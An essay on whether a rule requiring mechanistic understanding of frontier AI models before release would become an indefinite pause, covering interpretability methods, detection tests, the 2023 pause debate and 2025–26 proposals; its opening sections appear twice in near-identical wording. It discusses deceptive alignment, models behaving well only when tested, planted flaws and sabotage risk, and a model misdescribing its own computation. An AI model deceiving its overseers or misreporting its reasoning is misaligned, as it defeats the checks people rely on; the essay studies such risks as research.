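# Requiring mechanistic understanding before frontier AI is deployed: would it amount to an indefinite pause?

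## What mechanistic understanding is and what a rule could require

An understanding requirement would bar an AI model from deployment, meaning use by anyone outside the company that built it, until people can explain to a stated standard how the model works inside. It would target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Nobody can yet fully explain how any frontier model works inside, not even its developers. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop releases from the day it took effect until researchers could give such an explanation. If they never could, the result would be a de facto moratorium, a halt caused by a condition nobody can meet rather than by a declared ban.

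Whether that happens depends on what "explain" means and on what exactly the rule forbids.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and a training procedure, which repeatedly nudges the parameters towards values that give better outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the process in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but not the position of each leaf.

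Developers can read every parameter in their model, but a list of billions of numbers doesn't by itself explain how the model works. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either, because its explanation can differ from the computation it performed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Claude's written explanation instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

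Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, not only by its inputs and outputs.

### Features, superposition and circuits

The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that represents a concept. In image models, a single neuron (one of the network's small units) sometimes handles one concept. Researchers have found neurons that respond to cars and others that respond to wheels. But in language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

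The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. A layer's activity can be described as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each feature *i* is a direction *W*ᵢ in that space, and when several features are active the layer's activity is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more at *nearly* right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more than two, at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference,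 because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but this matters little if the neighbours rarely fire together. Elhage and colleagues left open how far this applies to real networks.

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It learns to express each state of a layer as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and to rebuild the original state from those entries. Many of the entries match concepts that people recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If he's right, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features.

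A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from question to answer. To learn that, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. The standard small example is the question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" Anthropic's researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This indicates that the model used the Texas step to reach its answer rather than simply recalling a memorised one, because changing a by-product would have left the answer the same.

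The researchers needed a few hours to understand a circuit like this on a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method still captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Three standards that a rule could set

None of this specifies what a law should require. Amodei, who wants far more interpretability research, opposes a mandate at this stage partly because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." There are at least three possible requirements, and some would be far harder to meet than others.

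The most demanding kind of understanding is **complete reverse engineering**. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the plain outline a programmer writes before the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the job into steps: take the network apart, describe what each part does, then check the descriptions. It ties understanding to the ability to predict what the network will do on arbitrary inputs.

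As evidence, the developer could hand over the description for an examiner to run in place of the model, counting how often the two agree. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did something close to this with a small 18-layer model. They replaced part of its machinery with interpretable features and compared the next word that each version ranked as most likely. The two versions agreed on half of a varied set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. Even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that they worked the same way, because two programs can reach the same answer by different routes. So the researchers also altered individual features and found that the effects mostly spread through the real model as their diagram predicted. An examiner would want both tests, on inputs that the developer had never seen. The examiner would also want to know why the model moves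 information from one word to another, because the team's diagrams show only what information moves.

A weaker rule could let most of the network stay obscure if the developer could give **justified confidence that no dangerous mechanism is present**. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the claim he would like to be able to make. The proposed method is enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features or mechanisms and checking that none is dangerous. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces the idea to the toy-models paper.

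Elhage and colleagues recognized that a model needs some representation of deceit to follow the plot of *Othello*, so finding a "deception" feature doesn't prove that the model itself deceives. A developer would have to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that produce the model's own statements to a user. This would require a good argument that the list of features is complete and an account of what the worrying ones affect. In 2024 *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* noted that researchers had found several safety-relevant features that influence a model's output, but had not yet found the circuits that use them.

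In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity doubts that everything a network can do shows up as a feature, so a list of features may never be a complete account of the network. A chess-playing network might always move the knight legally by using many circuits and rules of thumb, without representing the rule for knights anywhere. If a harmful tendency were spread out in the same way, an examiner could check every feature and find nothing wrong. This seems to be the most serious objection to enumeration, because a bigger dictionary of features would not solve the problem. Olah himself calls the plan vague and highly speculative.

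Justified confidence might not require full enumeration. On Anthropic's alignment blog, the researcher Roger Grosse sketched hypothetical safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. In the one based on interpretability, the developer identifies "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraws the model if they activate more than a handful of times in use. Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find those features. Grosse acknowledged that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk", in a statement quoted in a summary posted as *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*.

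The least demanding candidate is **reliable detection of most serious problems**. It requires no claim about what the network as a whole contains. Amodei imagines a "brain scan" that would probably catch tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and he has set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. An ordinary blind test could provide the evidence. In an experiment he describes, one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

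A test of that kind has the large advantage of giving a regulator a number, but it takes more cases than one might expect. If examiners plant 20 flaws and the developer finds all 20, the usual 95% lower confidence bound on the true detection rate is only about 86%. To support a claim of 95% detection, the developer would have to find 59 out of 59. The calculation assumes that planted flaws resemble the ones that training produces unprompted, and I expect critics to attack that assumption first.

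## What mechanistic understanding is and what a rule could require

An understanding requirement bars an AI model from deployment, meaning use by anyone outside the company that built it, until people can explain to a stated standard how the model works inside. It would target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nobody, including the developers, can yet give a full explanation of this kind for any frontier model. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop releases from the day it took effect until the science could supply one. If the science never did, the rule would amount to a de facto moratorium, a halt that follows from a condition nobody can meet, without any law declaring a ban.

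Whether that happens depends on what "explain" means and on what exactly the rule forbids.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers don't write these numbers the way they write the instructions in ordinary software. Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and a training procedure, which repeatedly nudges the parameters towards values that give better outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape.

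Developers can read every parameter in their own model, but they can't tell how it works from those billions of numbers alone. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

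Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, not only by its inputs and outputs.

### Features, superposition and circuits

The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that represents a concept. In image models, a single neuron (a small unit of the network) sometimes represents one concept. For example, researchers have found neurons that respond to cars and others that respond to wheels. But most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

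The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts, or features, than they have neurons by letting their representations overlap. A layer's activity can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each feature *i* is a direction *W*ᵢ in that space, and when several features are active the layer's state is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more at *nearly* right angles.

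In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but this does little harm if the neighbours rarely fire together. Elhage and colleagues left open how far this carries over to real networks.

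To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It rewrites each state of a layer as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the original state from them. Many of the features match concepts people can recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If he's right, Anthropic had found about 3% of the medium-sized model's features at most.

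A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from question to answer, so researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. The standard small example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This showed that the model was using the Texas step and not just recalling a memorised answer, because swapping a by-product would have left the output unchanged.

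Understanding a circuit like this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method still captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Three standards that a rule could set

Amodei wants far more interpretability research but opposes a mandate at this stage, partly because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. There are at least three possible requirements, which differ enormously in difficulty.

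The most demanding form of mechanistic understanding is complete reverse engineering. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the plain outline a programmer writes before the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work into steps: take the network apart, describe what each part does, then check the descriptions. It links understanding to the ability to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs.

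As evidence, the developer could give an examiner the description to run in place of the model, and the examiner would count how often the two agree. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with a small 18-layer model. They replaced part of the model with interpretable features and compared the next word that each version ranked as most likely. The two matched on half of a varied set of test prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easy cases. Even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that both versions worked the same way, because two programs can reach the same answer by different routes. So the researchers also disturbed individual features and checked whether the effects spread through the real model as their diagrams predicted. They mostly did, with some deviations. An examiner would want both tests, on inputs that the developer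 had never seen. The examiner would also want to know why the model moves particular information from one word to another, because the diagrams show only what information it moves.

A rule could instead allow most of the network to remain poorly understood, provided the developer could give justified confidence that no dangerous mechanism is present. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim he would like to be able to make. The proposed method is enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features or mechanisms and checking that none is dangerous. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces the idea to the toy-models paper.

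Elhage and colleagues noted that a model needs some representation of deceit to follow the plot of *Othello*, so finding a "deception" feature doesn't prove that the model is deceptive. A developer would have to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that produce the model's own statements to a user. That would require both a good argument that the list of features is complete and an account of which circuits use the worrying ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reported that researchers had found several safety-relevant features that influence a model's output, but not yet the circuits that use them.

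A deeper obstacle to completeness is that some of what a network can do may not show up as a feature at all. A Google DeepMind researcher, writing in a personal capacity, raises this doubt in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A chess-playing network might move the knight legally by combining many circuits and rules of thumb, without representing the rule for knights anywhere. If a harmful tendency were spread out in the same way, an examiner could check a full catalogue of features and miss it. This is a serious objection to enumeration, because a bigger dictionary of features would not solve the problem. Olah himself calls the plan vague and highly speculative.

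Something short of full enumeration might still count as justified confidence. On Anthropic's alignment blog, the researcher Roger Grosse sketched hypothetical safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. In the one that rests on interpretability, the developer identifies "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraws the model if they activate more than a handful of times in use. Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find those features. Grosse acknowledged that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk", as quoted in a summary posted as *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*.

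The least demanding candidate requirement is to detect most serious problems reliably, without claiming to understand everything in the network. Amodei imagines a "brain scan" that would probably catch tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weak points in a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's stated goal is to detect most problems reliably by 2027. An ordinary blind test could provide the evidence. In an experiment he describes, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

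A test of that kind gives a regulator a number, which is a large advantage, but it takes more cases than one might expect. If examiners plant 20 flaws and the developer finds all 20, the result shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the true detection rate is above about 86%. To support a claim of 95% detection, the developer would have to find 59 out of 59. Examiners would also need to count false alarms, because a scan that flags every model would catch every planted flaw. These figures apply to real flaws only if the planted ones resemble those that training produces unprompted, which is probably the weakest assumption.

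Even this test has no agreed form. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize their field for lacking shared standards for success, so a regulator would have to design the test as well as judge the results.

### Safety by trial, without the mechanism

Drug regulators require evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, but not an explanation of how it works. Lithium is one example. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, Mogens Schou and his colleagues in Denmark tested it against placebo in the early 1950s, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mania in 1970. Pharmacologists still argue about how it works, so its safe use depends on trials and monitoring. The dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons, and doctors manage this risk by measuring the lithium in a patient's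 blood.

AI regulators could probably do the same for many uses of AI, but the comparison fails in two ways. Trials measure how often something goes wrong among cases like the ones tested. Olah points out that machine learning normally deals with averages of this sort, while the safety worry is about the worst case, on inputs unlike any in the tests. If a developer runs a million varied prompts without one serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about three in a million. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million similar prompts a day could produce 300 serious failures daily, even if no one tried to cause them.

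The other difference is that a model might behave well because it is being tested, which lithium cannot do. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing while pursuing others. Amodei likens testing for deceit from the outside to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which is not useless but is plainly unreliable. Orgad and colleagues go further and hold that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". That claim depends on the word "fully", though. Regulators didn't fully establish anything about lithium's mechanism either, but they judged the remaining doubt tolerable for a product that harms mainly the people who take it and that doctors can stop prescribing.

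### What the rule would forbid

A rule also has to specify which activity must wait for the evidence. It could bar training, the computation that sets a model's parameters; internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own unreleased model, for example to write code or do research; or public deployment, in which outsiders use the model through an app or a paid connection while the parameters stay on the developer's machines. Or it could bar only publishing the parameters, known as releasing the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power can run the model and nobody can recall it.

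A rule that barred training a model until researchers understood it would be circular, because they study a network by examining its parameters and activity, and before training there is nothing to examine. A workable rule would have to require testing the previous model and make the next training run depend on the result.

Barring internal deployment would hinder the research needed to meet the rule. Anthropic uses AI systems to label the features it finds, since no human staff could read 30 million of them, and in Grosse's sketch part of the evidence comes from watching the model during internal use. A rule on public deployment alone avoids both problems because the developer can still train the model, study it and use it in-house before release, though any danger from in-house use remains.

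A rule on releasing weights would restrict developers who publish their models but not commercial AI services. It would also hinder outside scientists, because most interpretability methods need direct access to the weights, as Orgad and colleagues note.

"No release without understanding" could describe very different laws, depending on the standard of understanding and the activity it governs. Requiring complete reverse engineering before public deployment would halt deployment, and nobody can say for how long. Applying the same standard only to published weights would halt open models at the frontier while other developers continued selling access to theirs. Requiring reliable detection before public deployment would be closer to an exam that developers could retake, provided that the regulator fixed the pass mark in advance. Justified confidence that no dangerous mechanism is present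 is the hardest standard to classify. It would be difficult to meet but would not amount to a halt if the regulator accepted a monitored list of worrying features, whereas requiring the complete list would halt deployment.

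## How a condition on release becomes a pause with no end date

People who draft a rule requiring mechanistic understanding before deployment may expect the first approval within a year or two. The rule could still halt releases for decades, mostly because of ordinary features of regulation.

### From condition to halt

Companies can sell most new products without asking anyone, and the authorities step in if a product turns out to be harmful. Under an approval rule, a company may not sell a product until an official approves it. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether the product is safe, because the rule keeps it off the market when it could otherwise be sold. David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, proposed a rule of this kind during an online debate about pausing AI. He wanted every country to ban the training or deployment of systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's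 leading model, unless an international regulator had reviewed them.

The developer also carries the burden of proof. Nora Belrose objected to this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that governments don't pause most new technologies, so the people who want a moratorium should have to make the case for it. That seems right about whether AI is dangerous enough to need special rules. But one could reasonably expect a developer to establish whether its particular model is safe enough to sell, since it has the model and the money to study it.

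Drug companies bear the burden of proof too, yet regulators approve new drugs every year, because a company with a good drug can pay for a trial that shows it is good. An AI developer with a safe model can't provide an explanation of how it works, because the science needed to produce one doesn't exist yet. Requiring that explanation would therefore block every new model, whether 95 out of every 100 were harmless or only five.

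Nor does the rule expire. A six-month pause ends unless someone renews it, whereas a condition without a date lasts until a developer meets it or the legislature changes it. Legislators can keep it in force by doing nothing. (Deadlines and waivers could change this.)

Officials could still soften the standard when they apply it, but they have a reason not to. They will be blamed if a model they approve causes a disaster, whereas the people who would have benefited from a harmless model they refused may never find out. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *C* the blame for a bad approval and *D* the blame for a needless refusal. An official who wants to minimise expected blame approves only if *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means that *p* must be below *D*/(*C* + *D*). If a bad approval brings 99 times as much blame as a needless refusal, the official will refuse any model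 with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. That threshold is too strict only if the harm from a bad approval is less than 99 times the harm from a needless refusal, and for a model that could cause a catastrophe, it might be more.

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that regulation tends to fail by preventing good things along with the bad. His examples are American nuclear power, drug approval and housing in San Francisco. He overstates the nuclear case, since dozens of reactors ordered earlier opened after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. But he doesn't treat overcaution as a decisive argument against regulating AI. He writes that someone who thinks AI could destroy the world should perhaps accept obstruction on the scale of San Francisco's housing rules.

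### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, made the main argument in that debate that a pause could become indefinite. He divides moratoriums on technology into those that end quickly, like the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that become indefinite bans. The second kind includes the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning.

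Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. He defines such a pause as society imposing legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than 10 years, compared with a world that left AI unregulated. The restrictions must have no fixed or predictable end date, but they don't have to last forever. By "advanced AI" he means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how likely a temporary pause or an understanding requirement is to become permanent. A national rule that kept new chatbots off the market for 15 years wouldn't count if advanced AI spread through the rest of the world without delay.

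Barnett's range is a personal judgement, and a commenter on the essay thought the true figure for a worldwide pause was zero. About ten governments would have to agree, and if each independently had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten did would be about one in ten million. Another commenter pointed out that the decisions aren't independent, because every government would be looking at the same facts about how dangerous AI is. If they all made the same decision, the chance would be 20%, which is inside Barnett's range.

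Barnett sees three ways in which such a pause could come about. Governments could ban advanced AI outright. They could extend a pause that they had meant to be temporary, as Germany did after 2011 with a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy. Or they could impose rules so strict that they work as a ban, which he thinks partly explains why American nuclear capacity has been flat since about 1990. (A commenter disputed that example and blamed poor project management for much of the cost of new plants.)

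An understanding requirement would cause a pause through strict rules, and Barnett expects something close to this. He doubts that companies legally required to "prove" their systems safe before release could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without "an incredible breakthrough in AI interpretability". He means strict proof, because the worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. His pessimism therefore applies much more to a requirement for complete reverse engineering, and probably to one for a full list of a model's mechanisms, than to a blind test with a pass mark.

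He also expects a pause to gain supporters. People who fear for their jobs might fight to keep a rule introduced for safety reasons. A "compute overhang" also makes a pause harder to end. Chips keep improving while training is paused, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models once the pause ended. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump, and the more reason governments have to put off ending it.

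Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he thinks a long one would probably be harmful. Extra time for safety research and policy is valuable, but each additional year presumably adds less, while the harms may keep growing. He stresses the difficulty of enforcement most. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might hold for only a decade. A commenter replied that such a ban would also remove the profits that drive hardware progress. Algorithms improve too, and Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Eventually, training a human-level system might cost around $1 million, and any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. He concludes that sustaining a worldwide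 pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, whose effects on political culture could outlast the pause. He also counts the prosperity and medical progress lost in the meantime, and a small risk that humanity never builds advanced AI.

Only part of Barnett's argument about a pause applies to a rule about release. A ban on development has to cover everyone in the world who could train a model, but a country that restricts public deployment mainly has to watch the companies that sell there, which doesn't require a police state. This makes a release rule less frightening than the pause Barnett describes, but also easier to keep in place for a long time. Barnett was sympathetic to requiring licences to deploy powerful AI systems. An understanding requirement is a licensing rule with a standard that is extremely hard to meet, so his argument mostly counts against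 how hard the standard is.

### Replies from supporters of a pause

Under Manheim's proposal, developers could release systems they had reasonably shown to be low-risk, and researchers could keep studying existing models and working on safety. The moratorium on each dangerous type of system would be indefinite but not permanent, because experts would relax the rules area by area as they came to agree that certain systems were safe. One commenter on Barnett's essay compared this to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power plants.

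Barnett answered that he had never claimed research would stop. He had counted the extra research time as a benefit of a pause. He also asked how anyone would decide that researchers had done enough, since people disagree about how risky AI is and how much risk to accept. He expected that at any moment a significant share of people would say the work wasn't finished.

The reply that developers are free to prove safety holds only if they have some way to prove it. Manheim admitted that it was unclear how a developer would show that a system was low-risk. If the law required complete reverse engineering, developers could not meet that standard for now, and the rule would work as a ban.

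Some supporters accept a pause with no end date because they want a long one. Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), argued for a long pause on the grounds that humanity is "radically unprepared on a technical level for smarter-than-human AI". Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, told Alexander that she wants enough time for safety research to succeed, or for people to stay alive if it never can. On her view, a pause that never ends might be the rule working as intended. This would follow if an unexplained model were very likely to be lethal, but that claim needs separate evidence. Failing to explain a model isn't evidence that it is dangerous, as lithium shows for drugs. A contributor to *Deconfusing Pauses* said that a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, but only if people eventually lifted it.

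Alexander quotes Manheim as mostly convinced by the debate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Manheim still doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely after everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. Alexander thought fears of a world dictatorship were silly, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. He was less sure that a pause would be short, since he had noticed how easily governments "effectively ban things without even trying". Barnett replied by email that housing was a poor comparison, because a ban on AI fails if a single country makes an exception. That is a fair point about a worldwide ban, but a national release rule can persist whatever other countries do.

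### How long the wait could be

A simple model shows how much depends on whether anyone can meet the standard at all. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Let *a* be the chance that the standard is attainable, and let *h* be the yearly rate at which researchers reach it if it is. With *h* = 0.1, they have roughly a 10% chance of success in each year that they haven't yet succeeded. The chance that the bar on release is still in force after *t* years is

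(1 − *a*) + *a*·exp(−*ht*)

The (1 − *a*) term covers the case in which nobody can ever meet the standard. The rest, which shrinks every year, covers the case in which somebody can meet it but hasn't yet.

| Attainable (*a*) | Yearly rate (*h*) | Still barred after 10 years | Still barred after 30 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 56% | 33% | 12.5 years |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 39% | 30% | 6.3 years |
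| 0.7 | 0.05 | 72% | 46% | 25 years |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 75% | 62% | infinite |

Faster research shortens the wait but can't reduce the chance that the bar never lifts, which is 1 − *a*, or 30% when *a* is 0.7. When *a* is 0.5 or lower, even the median wait is infinite. The expected wait is infinite in every row, but this is less informative than it seems, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the standard is unattainable would make it infinite.

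A legislature that waits to see whether anyone meets the standard should grow less confident with each year of failure, because failure is also evidence that the standard is unattainable. In the top row, confidence that the standard is attainable starts at 70%. It should fall to 46% after ten years without success and to about 10% after 30. After around eight and a half years without success, it becomes more likely than not that nobody will ever meet the standard.

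The model leaves out repeal, which is probably the most likely way for such a rule to end. If legislators also had about a 5% chance each year of abandoning the rule, the chance that it was still in force after 30 years would fall from 33% to about 7%, and the expected wait would fall to about 11 years. But many of the releases would then happen because politicians had abandoned the condition, and those AI systems would be as poorly understood as before.

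### Would a halt make the science easier?

The model treats *h* as fixed, although a halt could raise or lower it. The hopeful argument is that by the time interpretability researchers partly understand one model, developers have replaced it with a larger one, and a halt would let the research catch up. Alexander offers some weak support for this. In 2023 he asked a handful of alignment researchers, whose work is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and they told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, so they didn't need a newer model to make progress.

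A rule that covered only public deployment, however, would let developers keep training larger models for internal use, and they would presumably want approval for the newest. Researchers could study one model for as long as they liked, but explaining it would allow only that model to be released. Its successor would need its own explanation, though the tools might carry over. To stop developers from training larger models, a government would have to restrict training as well, and then the compute overhang would become a problem for the science too. Researchers might spend 15 years learning to explain one generation of models. If developers then trained a vastly larger model as soon as the restriction ended, the old explanations might not apply to it.

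A pause might also leave researchers studying the wrong models. According to Alexander, Belrose thinks that alignment research done before interesting AI systems existed led the field into dead ends, and that researchers need advanced models to experiment on. If the most worrying behaviour appears only in more capable models, scientists could understand the existing ones thoroughly and still know little about that behaviour. Some people in the debate therefore wanted any pause to come as late as possible, just before AI became dangerous.

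The rule's effect on funding could raise or lower *h*. Commercial developers pay for much of the research with income and investment that depend on releasing new models. If investors concluded that no release was coming, they might leave, and some researchers would follow them to other fields or countries. But the rule would also make understanding the only route to a new product, which would give developers a far stronger reason to fund it than they have now. Which effect is larger probably depends on how attainable the standard looks. Companies would spend heavily if they expected to meet it in three years, and much less if they thought nobody could.

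Fading interest could do more damage than a slow start. Suppose again that *a* is 0.7 and the yearly rate begins at 0.1, but that the rate halves about every seven years as money and attention decline. The yearly rates then add up to only about 1 over all future time, so even an attainable standard has a 37% chance of never being met. Including the 30% chance that the standard is unattainable, the chance of a permanent bar is about 56% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37).

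## Rules proposed in 2025 and 2026 that tie AI progress to a safety condition

None of the proposals below makes mechanistic understanding a condition of release. The closest comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants developers to stop at an agreed level of capability until they can better understand and monitor what AI does. The others make progress depend on scientific consensus, a working regulator or safeguards that an agency considers good enough. Several could still cause a very long pause, though not always because the science fails.

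### Bans on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement has no legal force and doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed. A large minority of scientists could still disagree after someone had found a good safety method. Scientists might also reach a consensus without mechanistic understanding if they came to trust another kind of evidence.

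Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill sets no condition for lifting its central prohibition, so only a new law could undo it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks in its definition of superintelligence, which arguably describes models already on sale. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition, covering AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

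The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion could cause the most trouble. A model that can write convincing dialogue for a lying character can presumably also deceive people, so on a strict reading the ban might cover every capable language model. Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to deceive people, but not that it is unable to. To prove that it is unable to, a developer would need something like the full list of mechanisms that enumerative safety calls for. The clause could therefore work as an unstated requirement for understanding.

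### A pause that ends when a regulator is ready

The same bill contains a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill's threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a covered model to fix a safety flaw.

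The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. This requires no scientific discovery, and a willing government can move fast. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after the 2002 law that created it, although it took over existing agencies. But the pause could last for years without any model having failed a safety test if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, Congress withheld money, or a president who liked the pause left posts empty.

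Once the temporary pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. The department would set the standard for approval. It could choose a blind test with a pass mark or demand complete reverse engineering, which would impose a de facto moratorium on new releases after the pause.

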